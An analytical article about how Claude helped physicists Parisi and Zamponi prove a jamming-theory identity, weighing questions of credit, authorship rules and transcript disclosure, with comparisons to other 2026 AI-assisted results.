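This is a convincing description of how Claude might have found the step, but if it settled who deserves credit, it would also deny doctoral students credit for their ideas. A doctoral student works on a question someone else posed, with definitions someone else wrote down, and often succeeds by bringing in a method from a neighbouring field. We don't usually credit the student's idea to the supervisor who set those constraints.

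The division in the headline doesn't quite match the record either. Claude's draft contained the derivation of the identity, which explains why a + b = 1 follows from the equations. The physicists could explain why the result matters, since they knew that it connects two theories of jamming, and why the draft's argument about K had to fail.

Zamponi considers it moot whether Claude matched patterns or was creative. The two physicists "could not see the path forward, and Claude did", he told Live Science. He also said that working with AI forces him to reconsider what he means by reasoning, intuition and creativity.

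His answer settles who found the path, which may be enough for a physicist who wants a proof. It doesn't settle whether the path was hard to find, because the two people who "could not see" it had particular expectations. That question matters to someone who wants to predict where such models will help next. If Claude succeeded by applying a familiar technique in a new field, we would expect it to do well on problems that resemble ones mathematicians have already solved, and much less well on other problems.

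### Did Claude produce the whole proof?

Taken literally, the claim is false. The proof starts from equations and a stability condition that five theorists derived in 2014. Claude's first complete version contained a wrong argument, and the correct version depends on a suggestion from Parisi. The authors then removed passages they found obscure and edited the rest.

Several journalists emphasise the human checking. According to Lee, it is up to experts to check what an AI offers and decide whether there is more to explore. The summary of *Claude hilft Nobelpreisträger, zwölf Jahre altes Physikrätsel zu lösen* (Hochwarth, 2026), an article on a German engineering site, states that the physicists solved the problem with Claude's help, but not without rigorous checking.

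Without the checking, the paper would have contained a false proof that f cannot fall below 0, and a careful referee would have been right to reject that part. But checking a proof is a different contribution from finding one. A referee who finds a gap in a paper, and even suggests how to close it, normally gets one anonymous line of thanks. Parisi and Zamponi did far more than referees do, mainly because they had helped create the theory, chosen the problem and prepared it for the model. "Claude helped" is still too weak a description, because the model supplied the central calculation and most of the first draft.

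### Two authors and a line in the abstract

Parisi and Zamponi are the paper's only authors. In the last sentence of the abstract, they write that they obtained the proof "through interaction with Claude", name the two versions and say that they verified the result themselves. In the acknowledgements, they thank Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan and Pierfrancesco Urbani, who developed the 2014 theory with them, and don't mention Claude.

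A person who had proposed the test function and drafted the text would have been an author, but journals do not grant authorship to software. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises scientific publishers, has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or handle copyright. IOP Publishing, a member, follows the same rule. Authors who use such a tool must disclose it and take responsibility for everything in the paper, including what the tool wrote.

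The rule makes sense for assigning responsibility. If the identity had been wrong, Parisi and Zamponi would have had to retract it, and nobody could have held Claude to account. But readers also use the author list to find out who had the ideas, and for this paper they would get the wrong answer. The wording of the disclosure is important because it has to correct that mistake.

The paper's wording about Claude's role varies. "Interaction" in the abstract could describe anything from a long collaboration to a request for help with the algebra. The second part of the introduction makes the much stronger statement that the model essentially derived the proof by itself. One more clause in the abstract would have made clear that the central idea came from Claude. Without it, someone who reads only the abstract, as most people do with most papers, will learn just that the authors used Claude.

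The deposited conversations show more than any such sentence can. Zamponi argues for publishing them because responsible use of these tools requires transparency. There is also a practical reason, which is that even honest authors can leave out something important when they summarise a long exchange. In the case of the jamming proof, only the transcript shows how much Parisi contributed to the most important correction.

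Publishing a complete transcript also exposes typing errors, wrong turns and questions that look naive afterwards. Parisi had little to fear from revealing that he had mistyped an equation, but a doctoral student might feel differently. If publication is voluntary, the transcripts could come mainly from people whose reputations are secure. Zamponi also wants universities to develop new ways of teaching students to use tools like Claude responsibly. Thesis examiners will face the same questions about hints, repairs and drafts, usually without a complete record.

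### Gluons, Erdős and fluids

AI contributed differently to other results from 2026. In February, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues posted *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a preprint about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The physicists had calculated by hand a quantity that describes how small numbers of gluons scatter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then conjectured a simple formula for any number of them, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. So AI supplied both the conjecture and the proof, whereas people had made the jamming conjecture long before Claude existed. The public record of the gluon work is less detailed than that of the jamming proof, so it is harder to tell how much the physicists steered the models. It consists mainly of summaries by the authors and by OpenAI, where some of the authors worked.

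Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to obtain a proof of Erdős problem 1196, one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. According to the article, the proof used a method that no human had thought of. In Futurism's *It Adds Up*, the mathematician Jared Lichtman, whose doctoral thesis centred on one of Erdős's conjectures, calls the raw proof "quite poor" and says that it took an expert to sift through it and understand the argument. The mathematician Terence Tao called the result a nice achievement that reveals a new way to think about large numbers, but added that its long-term significance was not yet clear.

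Compared with Price's case, Claude's method was less original, but its draft was much better. Zamponi could follow the main argument at once, and the draft's error was in a separate part. Price's case also weakens the idea that a model needs an expert's guidance to find a key step, though experts still had to turn his output into mathematics that others could read.

Futurism advises caution about such announcements because some don't hold up. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI and later a co-author of the gluon preprint, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published, which is a useful search result but not a discovery. No earlier proof of a + b = 1 has come to light, and the two people who published this one were the best placed to know of any.

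A proof can also be new while its main ideas belong to someone else. Scientific American describes a later AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insisted that credit for the key ideas should go to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who had developed the method that the proof relies on. He also wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The closest equivalent for jamming is the 2014 derivation of D = 2N, which in effect used f² as a test function. The people who derived it deserve credit for the condition, and two of them say they did not see the next step.

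### A different problem and newer models

The jamming conversation was a single example, and Zamponi's next project has gone differently. He is studying spheres that are placed at random and never move, and he has had to provide most of the ideas himself. He told Live Science that this suggests human guidance remains indispensable, "at least in this case".

The same physicist had very different experiences with two problems about spheres. A likely reason is that a + b = 1 was a precise statement about known equations, so a model could work toward it and a person could tell immediately whether the terms cancelled. A study of a packing process may require someone to decide first what to calculate. Two problems are too few to establish this, and the second project was still under way when he spoke.

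A newer model might need less help than Opus 4.7 did, and it would be interesting to test whether it could prove K > 0 without Parisi's suggestion. Someone would have to read its argument closely, because a + b = 1 is true even if the argument for it contains a mistake like the one in Claude's draft. The test is already harder to do properly than it would have been in the spring, because newer models may now be trained on the published proof.
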